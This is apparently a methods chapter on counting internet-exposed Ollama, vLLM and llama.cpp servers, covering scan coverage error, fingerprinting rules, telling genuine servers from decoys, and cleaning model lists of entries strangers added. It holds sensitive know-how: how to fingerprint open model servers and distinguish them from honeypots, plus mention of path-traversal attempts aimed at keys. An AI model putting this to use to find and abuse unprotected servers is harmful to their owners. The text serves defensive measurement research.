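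To find services by hostname, Censys collects hostnames from web redirects, commercial records of domain lookups, and the public logs of certificates issued to websites. It misses hostnames that don't appear in these sources. A tunnelling service can use one certificate for all its customers' hostnames, and the certificate logs then don't reveal the individual ones. Censys checks the services it finds by hostname monthly and those it finds by IP address daily.

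The number of Ollama servers reachable only by domain name is unknown. In its study of Ollama, Censys noted a "slew" of named instances but left them out of its count. In the FOFA data, Hou and colleagues found no domain name for 149,634 Ollama entries, or 96%. Either few Ollama servers are set up behind a domain name, or FOFA rarely finds the ones that are.

Adding named services can also inflate a count. Across all the types of software in that study, FOFA listed 6,206 entries under a single domain, all served by two Cloudflare addresses. Reporting named services separately is safer than adding them to a count of hosts.

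### Coverage error and sampling error

Servers that the search could not have found cause coverage error, and examining only some of the servers it did find adds sampling error. A larger sample reduces sampling error but not coverage error.

Hou and colleagues probed a random sample of 877 Ollama entries from FOFA, then all of them. Excluding generic replies, 15.3% of the sample responded, compared with 14.7% of all the entries. The sample was already accurate to within a percentage point, so more than 150,000 further probes barely changed the estimate. They also provided no information about servers missing from FOFA.

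The size of a coverage error depends on how many servers are missing and how different they are. Suppose a search covers a share c of all servers, and that a proportion p₁ of the covered servers and p₂ of the missing ones have some feature. The true proportion is c × p₁ + (1 − c) × p₂, so the search overstates it by

(1 − c) × (p₁ − p₂).

Suppose an index covers 75% of servers, and 40% of the servers it covers are on home networks, compared with 10% of those it misses. The index then overstates the share of servers on home networks by 0.25 × 0.30, or 7.5 percentage points. A random sample of 384 indexed servers has a margin of error of about five points, and a sample of 9,604 has a margin of about one, but a larger sample does not reduce the 7.5-point bias. Correcting that bias requires information about the missing servers, for example from a random scan of other ports.

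Estimating the total number of servers is hard even if the missed servers resemble the ones found, because the measurer has to divide the count by c, the fraction of servers found, and rarely knows c. The gaps below therefore need separate remedies.

| Gap or error | Effect on a count of servers | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-default ports | Too low | Scan likely alternatives and add candidates from engines that cover all ports |
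| A single scan location | Too low, especially for some countries | Scan from two or three distant networks |
| Blocks and opt-outs | Too low, especially for some hosting companies | State what the scan excluded and compare with another scanner's results |
| Lost packets | Too low | Probe again after a delay or from another network |
| IPv6-only servers | Too low | Check known IPv6 addresses, or limit the claim to IPv4 |
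| Several servers at one address | Too low if the unit is a host | Count services as well as hosts |
| Servers reachable only by name | Too low | Request known names and report the results separately |
| Several names for one server | Too high | Group entries by address and port, and don't treat names as machines |
| Stale or duplicate index entries | Too high | Remove duplicates and recheck every entry |
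| New or short-lived servers | Too low | Scan at different times of day and on different days |
| Changes in an engine's rules | Too high or too low | Save the query, its date and the returned records |

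## Confirming that a responding address is a genuine model server

An address that answers on port 11434 may be running Ollama, another program that copies Ollama's interface, or a decoy. Fingerprints can usually distinguish Ollama from other ordinary software, but they are much less reliable against decoys, which are designed to return the replies that a fingerprint looks for. A measurer therefore has to establish both which software each address appears to run and whether someone set it up to run models.

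### Evidence for the software, from weak to strong

| Evidence | Example | What else could produce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open port | 11434 (Ollama), 8000 (vLLM), 8080 (llama.cpp) | Any other program, or a firewall |
| Page title or icon | A page with "vLLM" in its title | A website about the product |
| Header or front-page text | "Ollama is running" | Anything that copies one line of text |
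| Version reply | A number from /api/version (Ollama) or /version (vLLM) | Other software with the same path |
| Well-formed model list | A reply from /api/tags or /v1/models | Compatible software, or a stored copy of a real list |
| Replies consistent with one another | Every loaded model also appears among the installed ones | A careful decoy, or a decoy that runs the real software |

A port number is weak evidence of which program is running because many programs share the popular ports. According to Praetorian's *Introducing Julius*, vLLM's default port is also the default for NVIDIA's NIM model server, the Kong gateway and the chat program SillyTavern. llama.cpp shares its port with another model server, LocalAI. Ollama's port is more distinctive. An unfamiliar port doesn't rule a program out either, since Izhikevich and colleagues found only 6% of TLS services on port 443, the standard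 port for encrypted websites.

Scan engines let users search for words in a page's title or for its favicon, the small icon in a browser tab. These searches work well for software with its own web page, such as Open WebUI, but poorly for vLLM, which is built for other programs to use and normally returns an error at its front page. A title search for "vLLM" will tend to find websites about vLLM rather than servers running it.

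Text from the server itself is better evidence. Ollama's front page reads "Ollama is running", and llama.cpp puts its own name in the Server header, a line that web software sends ahead of a page. vLLM's Server header contains only "uvicorn", the name of a Python web server that many unrelated programs use. A missing header is only weak evidence against a model server, because a relay can remove it, and nginx by default replaces the Server header of the program behind it with its own.

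A version reply requires the program to answer at a particular path in a particular format. But /api/version is an obvious name, and other developers use it too. A measurer can also compare the version number with the model server's published releases, since a version that was never released suggests an imitation.

Model lists have more structure, so an unrelated program is very unlikely to return one by accident. But other model servers return them too. Many copy the format of OpenAI's interface so that existing applications work with them, and some also copy Ollama's.

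The strongest check short of sending a prompt is to compare several replies. The llama.cpp reply that Hou and colleagues reproduce gives a file size of 5,725,151,232 bytes and 8,030,261,248 parameters, or about 5.7 bits per parameter, which fits the 5-bit format in the file's name. This match is some evidence that the numbers weren't invented, but it doesn't rule out a reply copied from a real server.

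Comparing replies from different addresses can expose copies. Ollama's model list shows when each model was last modified, to the nanosecond, so two people who installed the same model separately would almost never have the same timestamp. If 200 addresses return the same list with the same timestamps, they are probably decoys sending a stored reply, machines set up from one disk image, or a single machine behind many addresses.

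It also helps to request a path that doesn't exist, since a genuine server should return an error rather than a success message.

### How Julius combines the clues

Julius, an open-source tool from the security company Praetorian, automates most of these checks. It sends ordinary web requests to a given address, starting with those for the product whose default port matches. It compares the replies with six types of rule, which cover the status code, the content type, text at the start of the body or anywhere in it, and text at the start of a header or anywhere in one. A rule can also require that some text be absent, which Julius uses to avoid labelling LiteLLM as Ollama.

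Several products may match the same address, so Julius gives each one a specificity score from 1 to 100. A generic "OpenAI-compatible" match scores 30 and LiteLLM scores 85, so Julius lists LiteLLM first. The score only ranks the matches and is not the probability that a match is correct.

Praetorian lists the following signatures for the three model servers:

| Server | What Julius looks for |
| --- | --- |
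| Ollama | A JSON reply from /api/tags and the text "Ollama is running" |
| vLLM | A reply from /v1/models with the "uvicorn" header, and a /version path |
| llama.cpp | "llamacpp" as the owner in /v1/models, or "llama.cpp" in the Server header |

The vLLM signature is the least reliable because each part of it is common in other software, and only the combination is evidence of vLLM. The llama.cpp signature matches on either clue alone, so it still works if a relay has replaced the header.

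Julius mislabelled two other model servers, SGLang and KoboldCpp, as Ollama because they imitate its model list. Praetorian's *Julius v0.2.0* describes the fix, which was to require a field called "families" that Ollama includes in each entry. However, a genuine Ollama server with no models installed returns an empty list, which doesn't contain that field, so Julius would miss the server unless another rule recognised it.

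Praetorian's *Julius* (2026) reports fixes to 14 sets of rules after testing against real servers revealed more problems. One rule for recognising the model server DeepSpeed-MII by its reply to a health check matched every application built with FastAPI, a popular Python toolkit. Another identified an AI gateway by a generic /api/version reply. Header rules for five products never worked over HTTP/2, a newer version of the web's protocol, so they missed genuine services.

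Two censuses can disagree because one used an older set of rules. A measurer who saves the raw replies can apply corrected rules later without contacting the servers again. Praetorian says it tests each set of rules against other AI services to confirm there are no false positives. This helps catch cases where one product is mistaken for another, but a decoy that returns a copied Ollama list would still pass as Ollama.

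### What a 2.8% false-positive rate covers

Hou and colleagues' study, published in March 2026 using data from April 2025, is the largest attempt to identify this kind of software across many products. The team selected 15 programs that were popular, easy to deploy and well documented, and that had recognisable network features. For each program they wrote a FOFA query based on features such as titles, headers and default ports. They then inspected samples of the results and changed queries that returned irrelevant services.

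The final queries returned 320,102 services. The team classed about 46% of them as user interfaces or developer tools, including 24,531 copies of Jupyter Notebook, a general programming tool. The total therefore covers much more than model servers.

Hou and colleagues manually checked samples and found an average false-positive rate of 2.8%. They don't report how many services they checked or a separate rate for each program, so readers can't calculate a margin of error or tell whether the figure holds for Ollama. They checked only whether each service matched the intended program, judging by its banner, front page, headers and interface data, so a decoy with the right banner would count as correct.

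Some of the detailed results are hard to reconcile with such a low error rate. Jan, a desktop chat program, accounts for 28,445 services, but 28,421 of them were on port 443 rather than Jan's default port, 1337. The search feature listed for Jan is the word "Jan" in the page title. "Jan" is also a common first name and an abbreviation for January, so many of these services could be ordinary websites.

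The vLLM results have a similar problem:

| Server | Entries in FOFA | On the default port | Answered the probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ollama | 155,423 | 32,355 (20.8%) | 22,831 (14.7%) |
| llama.cpp | 4,234 | 274 (6.5%) | 319 (7.5%) |
| vLLM | 6,077 | 189 (3.1%) | 19 (0.3%) |

The query looked for "vLLM" in the page title, and about 95% of the 6,077 entries it returned were on port 443. Some may be real servers behind a relay that requires a login, which would explain both the port and the lack of replies. But ordinary web pages with "vLLM" in the title would produce the same pattern, so the entries are poor evidence of how many vLLM servers were exposed.

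Hou and colleagues' descriptions of their search queries are probably loose summaries, because the descriptions for Ollama and several other programs changed between the 2025 and 2026 versions of the study while the count for every program stayed the same. For Ollama, the 2025 version lists header text as the main search feature, while the 2026 version lists FOFA's own product label. The query file in the team's repository is therefore a better starting point for anyone repeating the search.

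### Replies from the Ollama entries

Hou and colleagues' two probes of the Ollama entries gave these results:

| Result | Services | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Sample of 877* | | |
| Any reply | 309 | 35.23% |
| Any reply, without template replies | 134 | 15.28% |
| *All 155,423 entries* | | |
| Any reply | 22,831 | 14.69% |
| Version | 22,503 | 14.48% |
| Loaded models | 22,375 | 14.40% |
| Details of a model | 15,452 | 9.94% |
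| Installed models | 7,001 | 4.50% |

The study's abstract calls the 35% a share of requests, but it is a share of services (309 of 877). More than half of those services returned only generic template replies, which the team identified by port, size and content. They suggest the replies came from default configurations, placeholder pages or defences against scanners. They found no such pattern in the other programs.

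The 95% margin of error for the corrected sample figure is

1.96 × √(0.1528 × 0.8472 ÷ 877) ≈ 0.024,

or 2.4 percentage points. The interval runs from 12.9% to 17.7%, and the full probe's 14.69% falls comfortably inside it. The uncorrected figure has an interval of roughly 32% to 38%, so the full probe can't have included template replies at the same rate. Hou and colleagues don't say so explicitly, but they presumably removed them there as well.

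The agreement doesn't confirm that 14.69% of the entries were genuine Ollama servers, because both figures would include any decoy that passed the template filter.

More than three times as many services returned a list of loaded models as returned a list of installed models, which is harder to explain. Ollama returns both lists without a login, so a genuine server that answers one request should normally answer the other. Empty lists don't explain the gap, because an idle server has no loaded models but usually has some installed, so discarding empty replies would have reduced the loaded count more.

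Decoys are also an unlikely explanation, because visitors request the list of installed models so often that a decoy's designer would probably include it. A processing or labelling error seems more plausible. Elsewhere in the text, Hou and colleagues give 14.40% as the rate for model details, but their table gives that rate for loaded models and 9.94% for details. They report that 22,503 services returned an Ollama-style version and 7,001 returned a list of installed models, but a reader can't tell which number is closer to the count of real servers.

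The team requested /api/running, which is not a real Ollama path, and none of the 155,423 entries responded. This served as an accidental control, because a web server that returns success for every path would have responded. The roughly 300 services that responded in the same way on the paths for generating text, creating models and deleting them are therefore more likely to be decoys that recognise Ollama's real paths than badly configured web servers.

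### Ports and domains that don't fit

Only about a fifth of the Ollama entries were on port 11434, even though Hou and colleagues' example query for Ollama requires both FOFA's Ollama label and that port. That query could not have returned the 123,068 entries on other ports, so the team must have run a broader one.

The entries were also spread over surprisingly many ports. The study charts ten ports, apparently the busiest in the whole dataset, which account for 43,869 Ollama entries, and the other 111,554 were on other ports. The tenth port had 937 services of all kinds, so if no uncharted port had more, the remaining Ollama entries must have occupied at least 120 ports.

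People who change Ollama's port or put it behind a relay could produce some of this spread, but they would mostly choose a few convenient port numbers. Hosts that each imitate Ollama on dozens of ports would explain it better. For example, 2,500 hosts that each answered on 49 non-default ports would produce 122,500 entries, almost the whole excess. A count of distinct IP addresses among the Ollama entries would test this explanation, but Hou and colleagues don't give one.

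Duplicate names affected the other programs more. The domain with 6,206 entries on two Cloudflare addresses has a name that suggests a sushi restaurant. FOFA's entries for it included 3,192 for ComfyUI (an image-generation program), 1,670 for Jan, 967 for llama.cpp and 22 for Ollama, as well as entries for four other products. Hou and colleagues think such domains belong to automated hosting systems that reuse prebuilt software.

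The mix of products makes ordinary hosting doubtful. Eight other domains, with names that suggest small businesses and personal sites, have nearly the same mix. ComfyUI makes up 42 to 52% of the entries under each of the nine domains, and Jan 25 to 28%. Independent customers would be unlikely to choose software in such similar proportions. A single operator or a shared page template is a more likely explanation, but the published data don't show whether any models ran under these domains.

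The nine domains account for 14,204 entries, or 4.4% of the total. If none of these entries is genuine, they alone exceed the 2.8% false-positive rate. They include only 50 Ollama entries but 2,250 of the 4,234 llama.cpp entries, so removing them would cut the llama.cpp count by more than half.

### Decoys

Srinivasa (2023) describes three common types of decoy. Low- and medium-interaction decoys imitate a protocol to different degrees, while high-interaction decoys are real systems, which cost more to maintain and are much rarer. A simple imitation may fail a consistency check or respond to a path that doesn't exist. A high-interaction decoy running Ollama would pass every test above because the software is genuine. It should be counted as an Ollama installation but excluded from estimates of how many people run models for their own purposes.

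Decoys can outnumber real servers by a wide margin. In *There Are Too Many Damn Honeypots*, Baines examined about 240,000 apparent internet-facing servers for Confluence, a program for shared company documents, and concluded that at most 4,000 were real. Baines also quotes a news report in which a Shodan search for the word "Confluence" returned more than 200,000 results, while a search for its icon returned just over 5,000. The icon identified real servers much better in that case, but only because most of the decoys evidently didn't copy it.

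Sudden growth in the number of matching hosts can be a sign that some are not genuine. Censys became suspicious when the number of hosts apparently running Ivanti Connect Secure, a remote-access product, doubled almost overnight. The number of services also began to diverge from the number of hosts. Many of the new entries resembled decoys that imitate several products in a single reply, which lets one service match searches for all of them.

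A decoy that answers on many ports distorts a count of services far more than a count of hosts. Censys found pseudo services on only 0.2% of hosts, but including them could change its count of web services by over 50%. Censys now marks these records so users can exclude them. FOFA's Ollama total is particularly vulnerable to this distortion because it counts services.

Censys had the same problem in its September 2025 count of Ollama servers. It found Ollama on 21,100 hosts in a one-day snapshot, more than half of them on Amazon's main network. Over 70% of the Amazon hosts had at least 49 services each, while no host had more than 26 on the network of Hetzner, the German hosting company with the next most Ollama hosts. Censys concluded that many of the Amazon hosts were decoys and excluded every host, on any network, that had more than 45 services. This left about 10,600 hosts.

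The evidence for the rule is good but incomplete. An ordinary rented server has little reason to expose 49 services, and the gap between the two networks is large. At least 7,400 of the excluded hosts must have been on Amazon's network (21,100 × 0.50 × 0.70). But Censys doesn't say where the other 3,100 or so were, and it didn't publish a check of individual hosts on either side of the limit.

The rule would wrongly accept a decoy with only a few open ports. It could also discard a real Ollama server if a company runs software for many customers behind one address and legitimately exceeds 45 services.

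The original 21,100 are hosts, but Censys describes the remaining 10,600 as hosts in its opening summary and as services in the main text. If they are services and some hosts ran Ollama on two ports, fewer than 10,600 hosts remained, and the filter removed more than half of the original hosts.

It is risky to rely on an engine's own decoy label instead of such a rule. The SANS Internet Storm Center noticed that Shodan's count of decoys on a Chinese academic network rose from about 600 addresses to more than 7.5 million in about a month, and thought a classification error by Shodan was the more likely cause. Automatically excluding the labelled addresses would have removed any genuine servers among them. It is safer to report the count with and without the labelled hosts.

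SentinelLABS describes no decoy filter for its count of 175,108 hosts. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), which reports 12,269 servers found by a scanner designed for Ollama, doesn't describe one either. Only 14% of the LeakIX servers were on Amazon's networks, compared with more than half of Censys's unfiltered hosts. The LeakIX scanner may have avoided many of the suspected decoys by chance, for example by concentrating on the default port, where relatively few of Amazon's Ollama hosts appeared.

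### Correcting for an imperfect filter

A measurer who knows how often a filter makes mistakes can estimate the number of genuine servers. Suppose there are N hosts before filtering and K afterwards. The filter removes a share s of the decoys, and wrongly removes a share f of the genuine servers. If G is the number of genuine servers, the hosts that remain are

K = (1 − f) × G + (1 − s) × (N − G),

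which rearranges to

G = (K − (1 − s) × N) ÷ (s − f).

If Censys's rule catches 90% of decoys and wrongly drops 5% of genuine servers, then

G = (10,600 − 0.10 × 21,100) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 9,990.

The filter would have kept about 1,100 decoys and removed about 500 genuine servers. These errors partly cancel, so the estimate is close to Censys's figure. However, about one in ten of the remaining hosts would be a decoy, which could distort any study of the models these hosts list.

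Both error rates are assumptions, and the result depends on them:

| Share of decoys caught | Share of genuine servers dropped | Estimated genuine servers | Decoys among those kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 1% | 10,600 | 1% |
| 90% | 5% | 9,990 | 10% |
| 90% | 20% | 12,130 | 8% |
| 70% | 5% | 6,570 | 41% |

The estimate depends most on the share of decoys the rule catches. If many decoys imitated a single Ollama server on a single port, the rule could miss 30% of them, and the estimate would fall by a third. Counting hosts instead of services has a smaller effect. If the 10,600 services were on 9,600 hosts, the estimate with the original error rates would be about 8,800.

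Checking random samples by hand avoids having to guess the error rates. The measurer examines some of the hosts that the filter kept and some that it removed, then multiplies the genuine share in each group by the group's size. Suppose 90% of 400 kept hosts and 5% of 400 removed hosts prove genuine. The estimate is then

10,600 × 0.90 + 10,500 × 0.05 ≈ 10,070,

with a margin of error of about 380. That would be precise enough for most purposes, and 800 hosts is a manageable number to examine. The margin covers only sampling error, however. If the checkers mistake decoys running real copies of Ollama for ordinary servers, the estimate will still be too high.

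## Identifying the models on a server

The model list on an exposed Ollama server may include renamed copies, models that run on other machines and entries that strangers added, so counting every line as one installed model will give misleading results.

### The fields of an Ollama entry

Ollama's *List models* gives an example entry for Gemma 3, a model from Google:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
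| name | gemma3 | The label the model has on this server |
| modified_at | 3 October 2025, 23:34:03 | When the entry last changed |
| size | 3,338,801,804 | Bytes on disk |
| digest | a2af6cc3… (64 characters) | A hash that identifies the stored package |
| format | gguf | The file format |
| family | gemma | The model's architecture |
| parameter_size | 4.3B | A rounded parameter count |
| quantization_level | Q4_K_M | The main storage format of the parameters |

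A live server would normally return the name as gemma3:latest. According to Ollama's *API*, names follow the pattern model:tag, sometimes with a namespace such as a user name in front. Ollama fills in "latest" when the user gives no tag. This tag can mislead because it refers to whatever the publisher offered under it on the day of the download.

Ollama's documentation defines the modification time as the time of the last modification, though insecurestack calls it the "last loaded" time. A model that someone uses every day can therefore have a date from two years ago. The separate list of loaded models is better evidence of use. Ollama's *api* (2025) shows that each entry has an expiry time, when Ollama will unload the model. With the default setting of five minutes, the last request ended five minutes before that time. Any request can change the setting, though, so the calculation is only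 a guess for a single server.

The family field records a model's architecture, meaning the design of the network, rather than its developer or the specific model, so it is easy to misread. An older example in Ollama's documentation lists codellama:13b, Meta's programming model, under the family "llama". Ollama also reports Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, and SmolLM2, from Hugging Face, as "llama" because they use Meta's design.

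The quantization label doesn't describe every part of the file either. The Gemma entry works out at

(3.34 × 10⁹ bytes × 8) ÷ (4.3 × 10⁹ parameters) ≈ 6.2 bits per parameter,

compared with 4.9 for the llama3.1:8b file with the same Q4_K_M label. Gemma 3 can interpret images, and the part that does so is probably stored at higher precision. A check that rejects entries because their size doesn't match the label needs to allow for this.

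### Lists from vLLM and llama.cpp

The other two model servers return less information, and their lists cover something different.

| | Ollama | vLLM | llama.cpp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models listed | All installed models, plus cloud entries | The model being served, plus any adapters | Usually the one loaded model |
| Name | Model and tag | Published name, file path or the operator's alias | File path or the operator's alias |
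| Hash | Yes | No | No |
| Parameter count | Rounded | No | Exact |
| Quantization | Label | Only if it's in the name | Can be estimated from the file size |
| Time | Last modification | Time of the reply | Time of the reply |

An adapter is a small file of extra parameters that changes how a model behaves. vLLM can serve several adapters on top of one model, and it lists each as if it were a model. It also reports the "root" of each entry, the name or path it loaded the model from. If an operator serves a Qwen model under the alias "assistant", the root will often still contain "Qwen".

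llama.cpp gives the exact parameter count and file size, so a measurer can estimate the number of bits per parameter even if the operator has renamed the file. But many fine-tuned models have the same number of parameters as the original, so these figures can't identify a specific model.

Trend Micro, a security company, noted in 2024 that Ollama could host many models at once, while llama.cpp's interface covered little more than running a model. Recent versions of llama.cpp can also manage several models, though one is still typical. Adding up the models each program lists would therefore overstate Ollama's share of models in service. An Ollama server with ten installed models and none in memory would count ten times as much as a busy vLLM server serving one model. A fair comparison would use Ollama's list of loaded models.

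### Digests and names

Anyone who can reach Ollama's interface can copy a model to a new name, so the name is weak evidence of what a model is. The digest is much better evidence. It is the output of SHA-256, a function that turns any amount of data into 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing one byte of the data gives a completely different value, and nobody knows how to construct two inputs that give the same value. If two servers truthfully report the same digest, they hold the same package.

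Ollama's documentation describes the digest as a hash of the model's contents, but Ollama computes it from the manifest, a small file that contains a separate hash for each part of the package. These parts include the weights, the template that arranges a conversation in the form the model expects, any system prompt, and the default settings. Copying a model to a new name leaves the manifest unchanged, so a copy of llama3.2:3b named "gpt-4o" keeps the original's digest.

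The measurer needs a reference table to recognise that digest. Ollama's public library shows a shortened digest next to each tag, but publishers sometimes replace a package and keep the tag. An old server may then hold a digest that the library no longer shows, so the table should include past versions.

A matching digest identifies the package, but a different digest doesn't prove that the model is different:

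| Change | Digest | Other fields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying the model to a new name | Same | Only the name and modification time change |
| Re-quantizing it | Different | Quantization and size change |
| Fine-tuning it | Different | Family and parameter count usually stay the same |
| Adding an adapter | Different | Family usually stays the same |
| Editing the template or system prompt | Different | Family, parameter count and quantization stay the same |
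| Downloading a package the publisher has updated | Different | The name stays the same, and others may change |

Suppose 100 servers hold Llama 3.1 8B. Sixty have the standard package, 25 have the package with a custom system prompt, and 15 have an 8-bit version. A search for the standard digest finds only 60 of them. Counting distinct digests would overcount the models, because the 25 custom prompts would look like 25 different models.

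The details request described earlier can resolve some of these cases. The reply usually includes the hash of the weights file, which stays the same when an owner edits only the template or system prompt, and can also include the parent model's name. Because of the privacy risk, the measurer should request details only for packages that the list can't identify.

A hash can't protect against a server that reports false data, because a decoy can copy a real digest as easily as a real name. Some relays that imitate Ollama's interface make up the digest, for example from letters in the model's name, and report the same round size for every model. A digest that isn't 64 hexadecimal characters is a sign of such a relay.

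### The entries strangers leave behind

Rapid7's November scan is the best evidence of how far model lists differ from what owners installed. Cornelißen breaks down the traces on the 4,209 servers (54.8%) that showed signs of outside access:

| Trace in the model list | Servers | Share of all 7,675 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Markers such as "zzvitals-beacon" or "verif_sys" | 3,091 | 40.3% |
| Models loaded from a bare IP address and port | 1,817 | 23.7% |
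| Models from free tunnels or throwaway registries | 1,721 | 22.4% |
| Names such as gpt-4o, gpt-4 and claude-3-opus | 1,190 | 15.5% |
| Encoded file paths | 55 | 0.7% |

The rows add up to 7,874, so many servers had more than one type of trace. The markers seem to be left by scripts that test whether a server accepts commands, and some contain the server's own IP address. A stranger who makes a server download a model from an address they control also learns that the server can connect to the outside. Some markers created in June were still there in November, so the 54.8% is the share of servers that strangers had changed at some point, not the share they were using on the day of the scan.

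The encoded paths pointed to password files, environment variables, Amazon cloud settings and, on ten servers, Ollama's private key. They look like attempts to exploit Probllama, a flaw that Ollama fixed in version 0.1.34. Rapid7 didn't know which versions the 55 servers ran and had no evidence that the attempts worked.

The names of paid models are less convincing evidence of outside access. Cornelißen reasonably suggests that these are probably small models under false names, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus for download. But the owner, rather than an outsider, could have renamed them. Some applications request only OpenAI's model names, and copying a local model under the name "gpt-4o" makes them work without other changes. The name could also be accurate, because a relay that imitates Ollama may pass requests to the real model using the owner's paid account.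 Digests and file sizes would help distinguish these cases.

Rapid7's main finding would hold even if every such name had an innocent explanation. The markers alone were on 3,091 servers, so at least 40% had a trace that an owner would be unlikely to create. The share that strangers had used could also be higher than 54.8%, because sending a prompt doesn't change the model list and, as Cornelißen points out, strangers can delete the entries they add.

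Decoys make the percentage less certain. According to Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* (2026), Rapid7 warned that exposure statistics should exclude probable decoys. Neither Ransomfeed nor Cornelißen says whether the count of 7,675 excludes them. A decoy running real Ollama would collect markers over time and raise the percentage, while one that returns a fixed list without markers would lower it.

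### Cloud entries

Rapid7's scan found a ":cloud" entry on 79% of servers. This share may be slightly too low if Rapid7 searched for that exact suffix, because the example in Ollama's *cloud models*, gpt-oss:120b-cloud, ends in "-cloud". A better test is whether the entry has a value for remote_host, the field that gives the address of the server where the model runs. Ollama also lets users create entries that point to other remote hosts, so this test finds models on machines outside Ollama's service as well.

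Rapid7's figures don't establish that four in five owners use Ollama's cloud service, because they don't show how many of the cloud entries came from owners. Strangers may have added some of them. An entry takes almost no disk space, and a stranger looking for a signed-in account to exploit would have good reason to add one. Ransomfeed reports that Rapid7 found no successful abuse of owners' subscriptions, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because Rapid7 read only the lists.

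A cloud entry may refer to a model that no longer exists. Ollama's *Cloud* says the company may retire cloud models as newer ones become available, and an old entry can stay in the list afterwards.

### Cleaning a list before counting

The Rapid7 findings and the behaviour of digests suggest the following steps:

1. Save the original list, and record an empty list separately from a failed request.
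2. Move entries with a remote host or a cloud suffix into a separate count.
3. Remove known markers and encoded file paths, but keep the server in the study and record that it had them.
4. Flag models from bare IP addresses, tunnels and throwaway registries.
5. Count each digest once per server, whatever names it has.
6. Identify packages by digest where possible. Otherwise report only the family, parameter count and quantization.
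7. Count embedding models separately. These turn text into numbers for use in search and don't write replies.

An invented server with seven entries shows how much this can matter:

| Entry | Evidence | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| llama3.1:8b | Digest matches the library | Count as Llama 3.1 8B |
| assistant:latest | Same digest as the entry above | Don't count again |
| gpt-4o:latest | Digest of llama3.2:3b | Count as Llama 3.2 3B and flag the name |
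| support-bot:latest | Family llama, 8.0B, unknown digest | Count as an unidentified 8B model |
| nomic-embed-text:latest | Known embedding model | Count separately |
| gpt-oss:120b-cloud | Has a remote host | Count separately |
| zzvitals-beacon:latest | Known marker | Remove and flag the server |

The seven entries reduce to three local packages that generate text. Two of these may contain the same weights, since support-bot could be Llama 3.1 8B with a custom system prompt.

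Removing markers matters most when counting distinct models. If 3,000 markers each contained a different IP address, a count of distinct names would include 3,000 models that nobody uses.

Filtering model names by keyword can remove genuine models. Cornelißen advises owners to look for names containing "beacon", "verify", "probe" or "pwn", which works when an owner can compare the list with what the team installed. A researcher has no such record, and a company might well name its own model "invoice-verify". Researchers should therefore flag such names for checking rather than remove them automatically.

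These rules won't catch an ordinary model, such as llama3.2:3b, that a stranger downloaded to someone else's server, because its entry looks the same as one the owner added. A measurer can get some idea of the effect by calculating each share twice, once for all servers and once for those without traces. Rapid7 had 3,466 servers without traces, enough for a margin of error under two percentage points. But a server without traces may have been online for less time, so a difference between the two shares wouldn't all be due to strangers.

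### Choosing a denominator

A statement such as "Llama has a 50% share" is incomplete without the total it refers to. Suppose 98 hosts hold 2 models each and 2 hosts hold 50 each. The two large hosts are 2% of the hosts but hold 100 of the 296 listed models, or 34%.

Suppose 49 of the small hosts have one Llama model each and the large hosts have ten each. The small hosts were online for 10 days and the large hosts for 200.

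| Denominator | Calculation | Llama's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hosts with at least one Llama model | (49 + 2) ÷ 100 | 51% |
| Listed models | (49 + 20) ÷ 296 | 23% |
| Listed models, with every host given equal weight | (49 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.2) ÷ 100 | 25% |
| Host-days (one host seen on one day) | (49 × 10 + 2 × 200) ÷ (98 × 10 + 2 × 200) | 64% |

All four figures are correct. The share of hosts is the right one for estimating how many machines a flaw in Llama could affect. Host-days are better for judging how likely a visitor on a given day is to find a Llama model. The share of listed models describes the combined catalogue, but a few large collections can dominate it. Shares of hosts can add up to more than 100%, because one host may have models from several families.

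Researchers also have to choose whether to include hosts that returned no model list when they calculate percentages. SentinelLABS doesn't say how many of its 175,108 hosts returned one. If only 80% did, a format found on 48% of all hosts would be on 60% of the hosts that returned a list.

### Model families and list sizes

The largest set of results on model families comes from the 2025 scans by SentinelLABS and Censys, published in January 2026. Llama ranked first, Qwen2 second and Gemma2 third, whether SentinelLABS counted observations, hosts or host-days. A small share of hosts produced most of the observations, but if those hosts had run an unusual mix of models, the ranking by observations would probably have differed from the ranking by hosts.

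But the three rankings use the same family labels, so they could agree even if the labels were wrong. SentinelLABS doesn't explain how it assigned families, but the name "Qwen2" suggests it used Ollama's family field, which is also "qwen2" for the later Qwen2.5 models. If so, "Llama" would also include Mistral 7B, SmolLM2 and other models built on Meta's design. The result is good evidence that a few architectures dominate, but weaker evidence of which developers' models people chose.

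The same problem affects the most common combination. SentinelLABS found both llama and qwen2 on 40,694 hosts, 52% of those with more than one family. That implies about 78,000 hosts with several families, or 45% of the total. SentinelLABS suggests that operators keep both to compare them, have a backup or handle different tasks. But DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 with smaller versions, some built on Qwen and others on Llama. Someone who tried two sizes of DeepSeek R1 could therefore appear in the data as running both llama and qwen2.

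The average number of models per observation rose from 3 in March to 4 in September through December. SentinelLABS sees this as a shift towards running several models. But it doesn't describe cleaning the model lists, so part of the rise could come from models that strangers added to the servers or from cloud models, which Ollama introduced in September 2025.

Most lists were short. The most common size was 2 or 3 models, on 41% of hosts, and only 1.46% of hosts (about 2,560) had 20 or more. If the average host had four models, those large collections would make up at least

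0.0146 × 20 ÷ 4 ≈ 7%

of all listed models, about five times their share of hosts. The actual figure is probably higher, since 20 is the minimum for this group.

### Quantization and model size

SentinelLABS found the Q4_K_M format on 48% of hosts, and found that all 4-bit formats together made up 72% of quantizations. These percentages have different bases, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the share of other 4-bit formats.

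Default downloads probably explain much of the preference for 4-bit files, which SentinelLABS attributes to limited memory. For many models, Ollama's library supplies a Q4_K_M file unless the user gives a special tag, as in the Gemma example. SentinelLABS also reports that Q4_K_M was the most common format on every type of network, including those of the largest cloud companies. If owners were choosing formats to suit their hardware, the ranking of formats would be more likely to differ between home computers and data centres. Memory limits still matter, because they are a reason for making 4-bit files the default.

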